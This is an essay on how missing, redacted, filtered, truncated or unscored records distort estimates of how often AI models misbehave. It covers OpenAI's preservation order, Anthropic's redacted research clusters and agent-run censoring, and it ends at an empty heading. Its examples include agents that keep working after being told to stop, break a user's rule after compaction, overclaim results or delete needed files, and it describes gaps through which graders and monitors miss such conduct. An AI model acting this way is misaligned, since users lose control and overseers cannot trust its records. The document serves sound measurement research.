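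Checking one interaction at a time misses harm that only becomes visible over several. A person might spread a dangerous request across accounts, or an agent might keep working after its user tells it to stop. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is an automated system that looks for such patterns across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. In August OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

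OpenAI could report alerts per 100,000 interactions, by category and severity, and compare the rates from month to month. If the automated check were good enough, conversations that OpenAI never stored would not count as missing, but only for the behavior the check looks for. OpenAI describes signals about misuse and about agents that exceed their authority, but does not list fabricated facts.

OpenAI can't check later whether the verdicts were right, because it no longer has the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check raises 30 alerts per 100,000 interactions and catches half of all harmful ones. If it also raises a false alarm on one in 5,000 harmless interactions, about 20 of the 30 alerts are false, and the true rate is about 20 per 100,000. If it raises no false alarms, the true rate is 60. Staff could work out which figure was closer by reading some flagged and unflagged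 interactions, but without the text, OpenAI would have to use error rates from traffic it can read, which might not hold for a bank or a hospital. It also couldn't run a better grader on last year's interactions, or search them for a kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought of at the time.

Customers can choose to share content with OpenAI to appeal a decision or help investigate abuse. This content would be a poor basis for estimating how often alerts are wrong, because a customer flagged by mistake has more reason to share it than one that was planning an attack. False alarms would be overrepresented among the alerts OpenAI could check, and using those alerts to correct the count would make the estimated misbehavior rate too low. It might be better for customers to run a new grader on their own stored logs and return only totals, but OpenAI did not describe such a plan in its August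 announcement.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers to accept 30-day retention if they wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That gave Anthropic a month to recheck a verdict against the text. It has since moved to soften the rule with a program under which companies that require zero retention keep the data on their own servers or with particular cloud providers.

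### The order to keep deleted chats

Finding out whether people delete harmful chats more often requires storing deleted chats long enough to compare them with the ones people keep. A copyright lawsuit made OpenAI store deleted chats in 2025. The New York Times, which had sued the company in December 2023, and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the model reproduced their articles.

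At a hearing in January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the copyright litigation against OpenAI, asked the company's lawyers to imagine a user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying. The user hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" she asked, as she recounts in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025). Statisticians would call this informative missingness, because whether a chat is missing depends on what it contained.

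On May 13 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, whether a user had asked for the deletion or privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that it was keeping "tens of billions of conversations", so the ones it had destroyed could add little. Wang refused because the argument assumed no material difference between the deleted logs and the kept ones. The judge was right about the statistics, since keeping more chats does not remove the bias caused by leaving out the deleted ones.

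OpenAI reasonably objected that there was not "a single piece of evidence" that people who infringe copyright are more likely to delete their chats, according to *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The district judge, Sidney Stein, nevertheless upheld the order on June 26. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be infringing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That inference was enough to justify preserving the logs, but it doesn't help estimate how large k is.

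The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API, except for customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had nothing to preserve. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new data on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified.

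### How the two pools could be compared

The court also asked for a way to find out whether deleted and kept logs differed. A draft plan from June 2025, the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), would have had OpenAI draw two random samples of US consumer data from April 14 to May 14, each with five million rows of prompts and answers. The first sample would come from all chats, including temporary and deleted ones, and the second would exclude them. OpenAI would search the prompts in both samples for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", then give the publishers the number of hits for each term.

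The same design could test for informative deletion in safety logs, with graders in place of the keyword search. If m is the share of answers in deleted or temporary chats, the misbehavior rate in the full pool divided by the rate among kept chats is 1 + m(k − 1). This is the correction factor in the formula for the true rate, and the developer could calculate it without estimating m or k separately.

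For rare harms, however, it would be better to sample the deleted and temporary chats directly. The observed rate of unsafe help with self-harm is 3.7 per 100,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tenth of all answers are in deleted or temporary chats and that the rate there is twice as high. Five million kept answers would contain about 185 cases, and five million from the full pool would contain about 204. Chance could easily produce that gap of 19. But five million answers from deleted and temporary chats would contain about 370 cases, a difference that would be easy to detect.

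A safety study would also have to compare the model's answers within the same topic, because a misbehavior rate depends on those answers and searching prompts shows only what people asked about. It should keep deleted chats separate from temporary ones, since people choose a temporary chat before it starts and delete a chat afterwards. It would also miss chats that users deleted months later. The draft's spring dates are a good choice because they fall almost entirely before the order that required OpenAI to keep deleted chats. People who later learned of the order may have become more careful about what they typed.

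By August 2025, the two sides had agreed on a sampling plan under which the publishers would receive keyword counts that could not be traced to a particular chat or user (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI, news outlets get green light to proceed with chat sampling plan*). The terms may have differed from the June draft. The court had the results by September 22, but the public version was largely redacted and the parties were still arguing (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI, news outlets at loggerheads over ChatGPT sampling in US copyright case*). So this comparison of deleted and kept chats has produced no public estimate of how they differ. The agreement that ended the preservation duty also contains no finding on whether the two pools were alike.

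### The privacy case against using them

A safety study that used deleted chats would override users' decisions to delete them. OpenAI complained in its appeal to Stein, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the preservation order forced it to "jettison its commitment" to let users control whether it keeps their conversations. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. Under those terms, its safety researchers could not use the data to estimate a misbehavior rate.

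Storing chats is a risk even if no researcher reads them. Torek warns that logs set aside for a court may be less well protected against breaches and misuse, and that opponents could use them in court against someone seeking help. The sampling plan returned only totals, which protects people from curious analysts but not from a leak of the underlying text. Storage could also make the data less complete. If abuse survivors stop asking chatbots for help because they no longer trust the delete button, they lose a source of help and the service has no record of what they would have asked.

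These objections are stronger against keeping everybody's deleted chats for months than against a study that uses a small sample within the 30 days before scheduled deletion, grades it automatically and keeps only the counts. Such a study would still be a new use of text that people had asked OpenAI to erase, so the company would at least need to tell users beforehand.

### The sanctions motion

The publishers also obtained a separate sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore could not be used to tell whether deleted chats differed from the retained ones. On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs and other evidence. They allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations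 that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with almost all of its API logs, and that it kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions.

The share of conversations deleted over the whole period is redacted. In an earlier filing, described in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, publishers accused OpenAI of destroying roughly a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. If that were correct, and a misbehavior were twice as common in the deleted conversations as in the surviving ones (k = 2), its true rate that month would be a third higher than the rate in the surviving logs. If k were 5, the true rate would be well over twice as high. The allegation covers only how much was deleted, and k remains unknown.

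In the motion, the News Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of replacing logs in the sample. They say it substituted over a million conversations because the originals had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample and allege that the changes under-represent conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved online content. Replacing a deleted chat with one that survived restores the sample size but not the kind of conversation that went missing. It also hides the loss from anyone who looks only at the final count. In a flow account, the deleted originals would still have to appear as missing.

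OpenAI rejects the accusations. When it fought the preservation order in 2025, it denied destroying data or deleting any in response to the lawsuit. In August 2026 it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Its lawyers argued that the publishers' sanctions motion mischaracterized events and was based on routine practices for exchanging evidence, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

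In March 2026, Wang had already postponed a decision on an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, lists court rulings up to October 2026, none of which decides the July motion.

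## Redaction, suppressed categories and filtered datasets

A company can store complete conversations but give researchers only part of them. It may remove names and phone numbers, withhold categories that contain too few users, or exclude whole conversations because of their topic or language. There are good reasons for these steps, mostly to do with privacy. But each step removes more of some kinds of conversation than others, and often removes the most from those involving rare or sensitive harms.

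The missing share, m, depends on who does the analysis. The company can usually go back to the original text, while an outside researcher has only what the company released.

### Removing personal details

WildChat is a public dataset of chats with a free chatbot, whose users first agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe using software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web links in at least ten languages.

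Redaction makes little difference to a chat about a recipe, but it can hide a harm that lies in the redacted detail. If a chatbot gives a stalker someone's phone number, a grader reading the redacted version can't tell whether the number was private, public or made up. The grader also can't tell whether a crisis line number was wrong, or whether a web page cited in a medical answer exists.

If redaction removes the harmful part of a conversation, the grader records the conversation as harmless, whereas a conversation that a user deletes is never graded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that 50 of those are harmful only because of a phone number or link that redaction removes. The grader would find 15 harmful conversations per 100,000 instead of 20, and m would appear to be zero. If the grader could answer "cannot tell", those 50 would at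 least show up as ungraded in the flow account. Grading the original text and attaching the verdict to the redacted copy would be better still.

### How Anthropic Insights turns conversations into counts

Outside researchers often don't receive even redacted text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of the company's usage data. A Stanford lab studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford lab studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time coding agents save. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

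The groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. If the question has a fixed set of answers, the system counts how often each one occurs. If it is open-ended, software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar answers into clusters with the k-means algorithm. Claude then writes a title and a short description for each cluster. The researchers see the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

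*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves out private information when it summarizes each conversation, and again when it describes each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no cluster with private information got through.

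Insights also recovered the mix of topics in 19,476 synthetic chats, whose topics were already known, with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that it can describe common uses, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a harm that occurs in a few conversations out of every 100,000, because a system could miss all of those and still score well.

### Why rare harms fall below the minimum

Anthropic's account of the pilot gives no figure for either minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how someone might extract private information from the system, uses 50 chats as an example. Other companies have similar rules. OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT use returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

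If a cluster needed at least 50 conversations, a figure chosen only for illustration, anything rarer than 20 per 100,000 in a sample of 250,000 would be too small for its own cluster. The rates OpenAI found for GPT-5.4 can indicate only the scale of what would disappear, because they are rates per reply for a different company's model.

| Misbehavior | OpenAI's rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in 250,000 | Reaches a minimum of 50? |
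|---|---:|---:|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 9 | No |
| Help with non-violent crime | 11.4 | 29 | No |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 806 | Yes |

The minimum number of accounts can exclude even a fairly common activity if only a few people do it. Five people running a scam might produce 300 conversations and still not appear. Heavy users also dominate some ordinary activities. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 English-language WildChat conversations involved generating fiction, including erotica, and that a small group of very active users accounted for much of it.

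Anthropic drops some clusters that are too small and merges others. The conversations in a merged cluster stay in the total but lose their label, so a handful of dangerous answers about overdoses could end up in a large cluster about medication. The system also assigns each conversation to only one cluster per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A conversation in which someone asks for help with a résumé and then mentions wanting to die might be counted under job applications.

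A larger sample would reveal rarer harms because the minimum is a fixed number of conversations, though it can't correct the bias from deleted chats. With 2.5 million conversations and the same minimum of 50, a harm would need a rate of only 2 per 100,000 to be visible. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so at that price the larger run would cost about $1,220. Researchers could also ask a fixed question about serious harm of any kind, because the combined count might reach the minimum when no single kind would.

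Researchers can sometimes work out the size of a suppressed category by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, the system reports that 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. For open-ended questions, a researcher could find how many conversations the automatic checks removed by subtracting the total in all the clusters from the number sampled. This would work as long as the company published the exact sample size and its staff hadn't also removed any clusters.

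### What Anthropic redacted by hand

Anthropic's staff then reviewed every open-ended cluster before sharing it. They shared most of the clusters that described people breaking the company's rules. They withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, but not of what those users were trying to do. They told the researchers which clusters they had changed or removed, and why.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the share of clusters affected in each study and the share of conversations those clusters contain. The last two columns below, calculated from those shares, show the possible range for a theme that makes up 2% of the released data and for one that makes up 0.02%.

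| Study | Clusters affected | Conversations affected | Range for a 2% theme | Range for a 0.02% theme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% | 1.9% to 6.2% | 0.019% to 4.3% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% | 1.9% to 5.8% | 0.019% to 3.9% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% | 1.9% to 4.9% | 0.019% to 3.0% |

For Stanford, 95.72% of the conversations are in clusters that Anthropic left unchanged. If a theme makes up 2% of those conversations and none of the remaining 4.28%, its share of the whole is 0.9572 × 2% = 1.9%. If all of the remaining conversations belong to the theme, its share is 1.9% + 4.28% = 6.2%. For a theme at 0.02%, the same calculation gives an upper limit more than 200 times the observed share, which makes the range nearly useless for the rare harms that a safety team cares about most.

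The extremes aren't equally plausible, though. People asking for recipes are unlikely to be in clusters about getting around safeguards, so for most ordinary themes the true share is probably near the bottom of the range. Harmful requests are another matter. When a user does get past a safeguard, the model has usually done something it was trained to refuse, so the hidden clusters probably contain more misbehavior than the released ones. That would put the relative rate, k, above 1, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell by how much. (Some of the hidden conversations may also be failed attempts, in which the model behaved well.)

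The affected clusters were also larger than average. In the Stanford study they were 1.9% of the clusters but held 4.28% of the conversations, so reporting only the number of clusters would have made the loss look less than half as large as it was. However, Anthropic reworded some clusters instead of removing them, and where the reworded description still shows the general subject and the count, less is hidden than the table assumes. Anthropic also gives one percentage for each study, and a study asks many questions, so the share hidden for any one question could be higher or lower.

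These percentages cover only the clusters that reached Anthropic's reviewers, so they leave out the automatic losses. If the minimum sizes and the automatic privacy check had already removed 3% of the Stanford conversations (an invented figure), about 7.2% of the original sample would be hidden, and the range for the 2% theme would be 1.9% to 9.0%.

Anthropic also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The 3.33% and 3.85% figures exclude this question. Removing a whole question for that reason deprives the researchers of a result but doesn't skew the answers to their other questions.

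All these ranges assume that the cluster labels are correct, which they may not be. Anthropic tells researchers not to use open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with a fixed set of answers instead, including one for "nothing notable". If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. The instructions for writing descriptions also favor clear statements of harm, so a label can sound worse than the typical conversation in its cluster. These errors would overstate harm, while redaction probably understates it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

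### The privacy audit

Readers can calculate a range only because Anthropic published these percentages. OpenAI published no such figures for its GPT-5.4 sample. Anthropic also released the exact outputs that the three groups received, so others can check their findings.

Before publishing the data, Anthropic also asked researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. It gave them a description of the privacy risks it was worried about and $1,000 in Claude credits. After two weeks they hadn't identified anyone, but they had linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases from the software.

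In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it will hide more rare harms. If the minimum rose to 250 users in a sample of 250,000 conversations, a harm that occurred once per affected user would have to appear in 100 of every 100,000 conversations to get its own cluster. A company could report more of these harms by drawing larger samples or by publishing counts for a fixed list of serious harms. A count of nine unsafe answers about self-harm, with no description of the conversations, would contain very little that an attacker could use.

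### Datasets without the toxic conversations

Public datasets often leave out offensive conversations. The extended version of WildChat covers April 2023 to July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public release contains 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. The release is therefore missing about 32% of the combined total.

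Excluding toxic conversations does little harm for many purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used 37,845 conversations from the non-toxic release to study what Australians ask for, and states the exclusion plainly. The exclusion is a much bigger problem for anyone using the same release to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the type of misbehavior.

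Suppose the filter removes 90% of the conversations in which a model helps with harassment, but only 10% of those in which it makes up a fact. These rates are invented. Suppose also, as in the table, that each behavior occurs in 100 of every 100,000 conversations before filtering.

| Misbehavior | Share of cases removed | True rate per 100,000 | Rate in the public release | Relative rate (k) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
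| Help with harassment | 90% | 100 | 15 | about 19 |
| Fabricated facts | 10% | 100 | 133 | about 0.2 |

The public release would make harassment look far too rare and fabrication a third too common, although the same filter produced both figures.

The harms a filter catches depend on what its makers built it to detect. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and one from OpenAI, on the original WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the team checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so either classifier alone would have missed many toxic messages. Of the users' messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.51% were sexual.

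The results are very different in *sharetrawl* (2026), a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had published online. *sharetrawl* keeps most toxic output, on the grounds that removing it limits research on real harms. AI models checked for a broader range of harm and flagged 6.15% of the conversations they scored. About 84% of the flagged conversations involved misinformation, and only 13% were sexual. The two collections aren't directly comparable, since people publish chats they find funny or outrageous, and *sharetrawl* labels whole conversations instead of single messages. Still, a filter that mainly catches sexual language would leave most of that misinformation in place.

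A filter can also remove conversations in which the model did nothing wrong, such as when a user writes something abusive and the model politely declines to join in. In WildChat, the classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's replies. The toxicity flag is therefore a poor substitute for having a grader judge the model's behavior.

Long conversations are more likely to be removed if one flagged message is enough to exclude the whole exchange. Suppose each user message had an independent 10% chance of being flagged. The filter would remove 10% of conversations with one user message, but 65% of those with ten. Harms that build up over many replies, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion, would then be much harder to find in the filtered data.

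Conversations that a classifier removes from a public release can count as "missing at random", because the classifier's flag alone determines whether a conversation is released. Reweighting corrected the rate for the deleted health chats, but it doesn't work here because the release contains no flagged conversations to weight more heavily. The dataset's owners would have to grade some of the removed conversations to estimate how often the model misbehaved in them.

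*sharetrawl* used a cheap model to screen conversations and a stronger one to score only those the first let through. To see what the cheap model had missed, the project ran the stronger one on 2,000 rejected conversations, and it flagged one. The project estimated from this that the 151,783 rejected conversations included about 76 harmful ones, and at most 429. The released data can't support an estimate for child sexual abuse material, because the project rightly screens it out before each release.

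### Filters built for other purposes

A filter can distort a misbehavior rate even if its designers weren't thinking about harm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks and occupations in O\*NET, a database of jobs. The index is meant to show how people use AI at work, so it makes sense to concentrate on conversations that resemble a job task and leave out, for example, an argument with a chatbot about an ex-partner. But such conversations may be important for a safety estimate.

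In an invented example, half of 100,000 conversations are about work and half are personal. The model helps someone harass another person in 10 of the work conversations and 90 of the personal ones. An analyst who sees only the work conversations finds a rate of 20 cases per 100,000, while the true rate is 100 per 100,000. Half of the conversations are missing, so m is 0.5, and harassment is nine times as common in them as in the visible half, so k is 9.

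How much data a filter removes by keeping only work conversations depends on who the users are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Coursework was about as common as paid work, so paid work made up roughly a fifth of conversations. Claude has a more technical audience. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites company figures showing that more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work, while computer and mathematical tasks alone made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. The same filter would probably discard much more of ChatGPT's traffic than of Claude's.

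Measuring what such a filter removes requires a collection that still includes the personal conversations. The AI Observatory, a public platform run by researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions, combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets. The conversations took place between 2023 and 2025 and involve 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' own reports.

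Researchers could apply a company's filter to a collection like this and compare the rate of harm in the conversations it keeps with the rate in those it drops. The resulting k wouldn't carry over directly to the company's own traffic, because all 5,000 users had agreed to share their chats and may use chatbots differently from Claude's customers. The company would also have to supply its own m, the share of its conversations that the filter drops. If k were 9, as in the invented example, an observed rate of 20 per 100,000 would correspond to a true rate of 100 if the filter dropped half of the company's conversations, or 52 if it dropped a fifth.

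## Cut-off transcripts, lost logs and answers that are never scored

Records can also go missing without anyone removing them on purpose. An agent reaches its length limit in the middle of a task, a server crashes before it saves a transcript, or a grader returns a verdict that the company's software can't read. Whatever caused the loss may also have made misbehavior more likely, so it may be wrong to treat such losses as random and drop the affected records. For example, an agent that keeps retrying a failing command reaches its limit sooner and may also be more inclined to try a reckless shortcut.

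### A thousand runs, two hundred of them cut off

Suppose a company grades 1,000 agent runs. Of these, 800 finish, and the grader finds misbehavior in 40. The other 200 stop early, and the grader finds nothing wrong in the surviving part of their transcripts. The estimated misbehavior rate depends on what the company assumes about those 200.

| Treatment of the 200 cut-off runs | Relative rate (k) | Misbehaving runs | Rate |
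|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count them as clean | 0 | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Leave them out | 1 | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| Assume three times the rate of complete runs | 3 | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |

In the last row, complete runs misbehave 5% of the time, so cut-off runs misbehave 15% of the time, which adds 30 cases. A company can end up with the 4% figure unintentionally, because a grader that sees half a transcript with nothing wrong will probably answer "no misbehavior".

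If the agent itself halted when the transcript ended, there is nothing further to find and 4% is the right answer. If the agent kept working after the recording failed, its later actions are missing data, and 4% is the lowest the rate could be. The log should therefore record whether the agent stopped when its transcript did. The rate under a higher limit is a hypothetical estimand, and to find it the company would have to estimate what the halted runs would have gone on to do.

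### Why runs stop early

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave each of nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research agent. Of the 1,602 runs, 224 hit the limit of the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Another 14 ended in an error, and 10 stopped in the middle of using a tool.

Truncation affected 64.6% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's runs and 52.8% of Muse Spark 1.2's, but none of Gemini 3.6 Flash's, although Muse Spark and Gemini have context windows of the same size. Muse Spark filled its window faster, and the three AI judges often tagged it for "tool thrashing". No truncated run satisfied a majority of the judges, so Brueckner and colleagues warn that filtering these runs out would raise the scores of the weakest systems.

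The judges applied the truncation tag in 16.4% of their assessments. They scored the truncated runs anyway, so we can work out k for particular failures.

| Failure | Truncated runs | Other runs (calculated) | Relative rate (k) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overclaiming | 19% | about 34% | about 0.6 |
| Tool thrashing | 16% | about 3% | about 5 |

A model has less chance to exaggerate what it achieved if its run is cut off before the final report, while thrashing helps cause the cut-off by filling the context window. Dropping the truncated runs would therefore make overclaiming look slightly more common than it is, and thrashing much rarer. Part of the difference between truncated and complete runs may come from which models produced them, since two models account for most of the truncation.

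Crashes and timeouts can hide misbehavior too. If an agent deletes a file that its own machine needs, the run may crash and leave no log. If it spends hours trying to break into a server that its user had put off limits, the run may be recorded as an ordinary timeout.

### Censoring and survival curves

When observation stops before anyone knows whether an event would have occurred, statisticians call the record censored. (The same thing happens when someone quits a chatbot.) A standard way to handle censored records is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of runs that are still clean after each step. At every step, it takes the number of runs that misbehave for the first time, d, and divides it by the number that were still clean and under observation, n. It then multiplies together the shares that stayed clean:

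share still clean = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 40 misbehaving runs began misbehaving in the first half of the task and 20 in the second, and that all 200 cut-offs came halfway through. In the first half, 20 of 1,000 runs misbehaved, or 2%. Of the 980 clean runs, 200 were then cut off, which left 780. In the second half, 20 of those 780 misbehaved, or 2.6%. The estimated share of runs that stay clean to the end is 0.98 × 0.974 = 95.5%, so the estimated misbehavior rate is 4.5%.

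This method uses the first half of each cut-off run, but it assumes that those 200 runs would have misbehaved in the second half at the same 2.6% rate as the others. Suppose instead that a safety monitor stopped them because they looked suspicious, and that 30 of them would have gone on to misbehave. Without the monitor the rate would have been 7%, but the curve would still give 4.5%. This is informative censoring, where the runs that stop have a different risk from the runs that continue, even after accounting for everything observed. The curve looks the same whether or not the censoring is informative, which is why clinical trials also run tipping-point analyses on this kind of data.

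In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) similarly assume that, for a given AI agent task, the time when something outside a run cuts it off is independent of when the run's outcome would have become clear. They explain that a fixed budget of steps or computing power meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail does not.

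*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents until they take an action that ends the episode, and censors any that haven't done so by a fixed limit of 20 steps. No agent can make its own cut-off come earlier, so the curve is valid up to step 20, but it doesn't show what would have happened afterward.

A limit that is fixed in one unit can vary in another. For example, a context window holds a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but a thrashing agent might fill it in 50 steps and a careful one in 500. A curve drawn by step would count the thrashing run as a typical run that happened to stop early. If the curve were drawn by token, the limit would fall at the same point for every run with that window.

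Even when censoring is unrelated to risk, it can leave very few unsafe responses to observe. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) studies how many responses a model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe and sampling stops after ten responses, only about one run in 100,000 would include an unsafe response.

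### Summaries that lose the rules

When their context window fills up, many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary and continue, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary leaves out the user's constraint and presents the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

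Suppose the constraint had been to ask before deleting anything. After compaction, the agent would be likely to break it, and a grader that read only the summary and what followed would see an agent doing what its user wanted. Compaction would have both caused the violation and removed the evidence of it. The run would count as complete and clean, so it wouldn't add to the missing share, m.

To prevent this, a company can store the original conversation separately and give it to the grader. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of compaction that writes the full earlier context to a file. This version did not consistently improve the agents' performance, but a grader could use such a file to check which rules the user had set.

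### Verdicts that software can't read

A complete transcript can still go unscored, because developers often ask a grader model to answer in a fixed format and their software rejects replies that don't fit. *AMEL* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, collected 84,088 replies that should have been yes or no, and its software could not read 7.09% of them. The failure rate was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. Opus and Qwen tended to give long conditional answers, such as ones beginning "This depends on".

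If a safety grader hedges most on borderline conversations, those conversations will drop out of the data. They probably contain far more misbehavior than average, since most production traffic is plainly harmless.

In other studies, grading failures depended on the grader or the material. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), AI validators left about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs unlabeled, and smaller models tended to fail more often. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that failure rates varied with the language, the model and the prompt. Some judges returned correctly formatted output with empty fields. Software that reads an empty field as "no" would record these failures as conversations without misbehavior.

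*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), an audit of AI housing recommendations, shows how a small loss of data can matter in a comparison between groups. Lo wrote 150 requests from imaginary renters in New York and gave three models 120 real listings to choose from for each request. Every request came in four versions: neutral, signed with a white-sounding name, signed with a Black-sounding name, and mentioning a housing voucher.

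Of 6,840 calls, 209 (3.1%) produced no readable answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, which handled most of the calls, failed on 4.74% of calls using the neutral version and 2.37% of those using the version with a Black-sounding name. Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those across the four versions (p = 0.007).

Lo had seen the danger in a pilot, where a length limit cut off 26% of a different model's answers. If the model wrote longer explanations for some renters than for others, more of its answers for those renters would be lost. Lo discarded the affected data and capped each explanation at 12 words, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

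Lo then calculated worst-case bounds by filling in every failed call first with the value that would most increase the difference between two groups, then with the value that would most reduce it. One outcome was how far the recommended rents exceeded those of the best suitable listings. For Luna, this gap was $5 a month larger with a Black-sounding name than with the neutral version, with bounds from $120 smaller to $140 larger. Lo also found that 39.0% of recommendations were worse than another listing on the same screen, judged by rent, commute and number of bedrooms. The bounds on that share were 37.8% and 41.0%.

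All the ranges for differences between groups include zero, but a range that also includes a penalty of $140 a month does not rule out a hidden disparity. Lo is therefore too generous in concluding that the finding of almost no disparity survives. The bounds support the 39.0% figure much better, because the missing answers can barely change it.

Such bounds would be nearly useless for a rare harm, as with the rare themes in Anthropic's redacted clusters. If a company observed 3.7 harmful replies per 100,000 and had lost 3.1% of its verdicts, the upper bound would be about 3,100 per 100,000.

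### Refusals left out of the score

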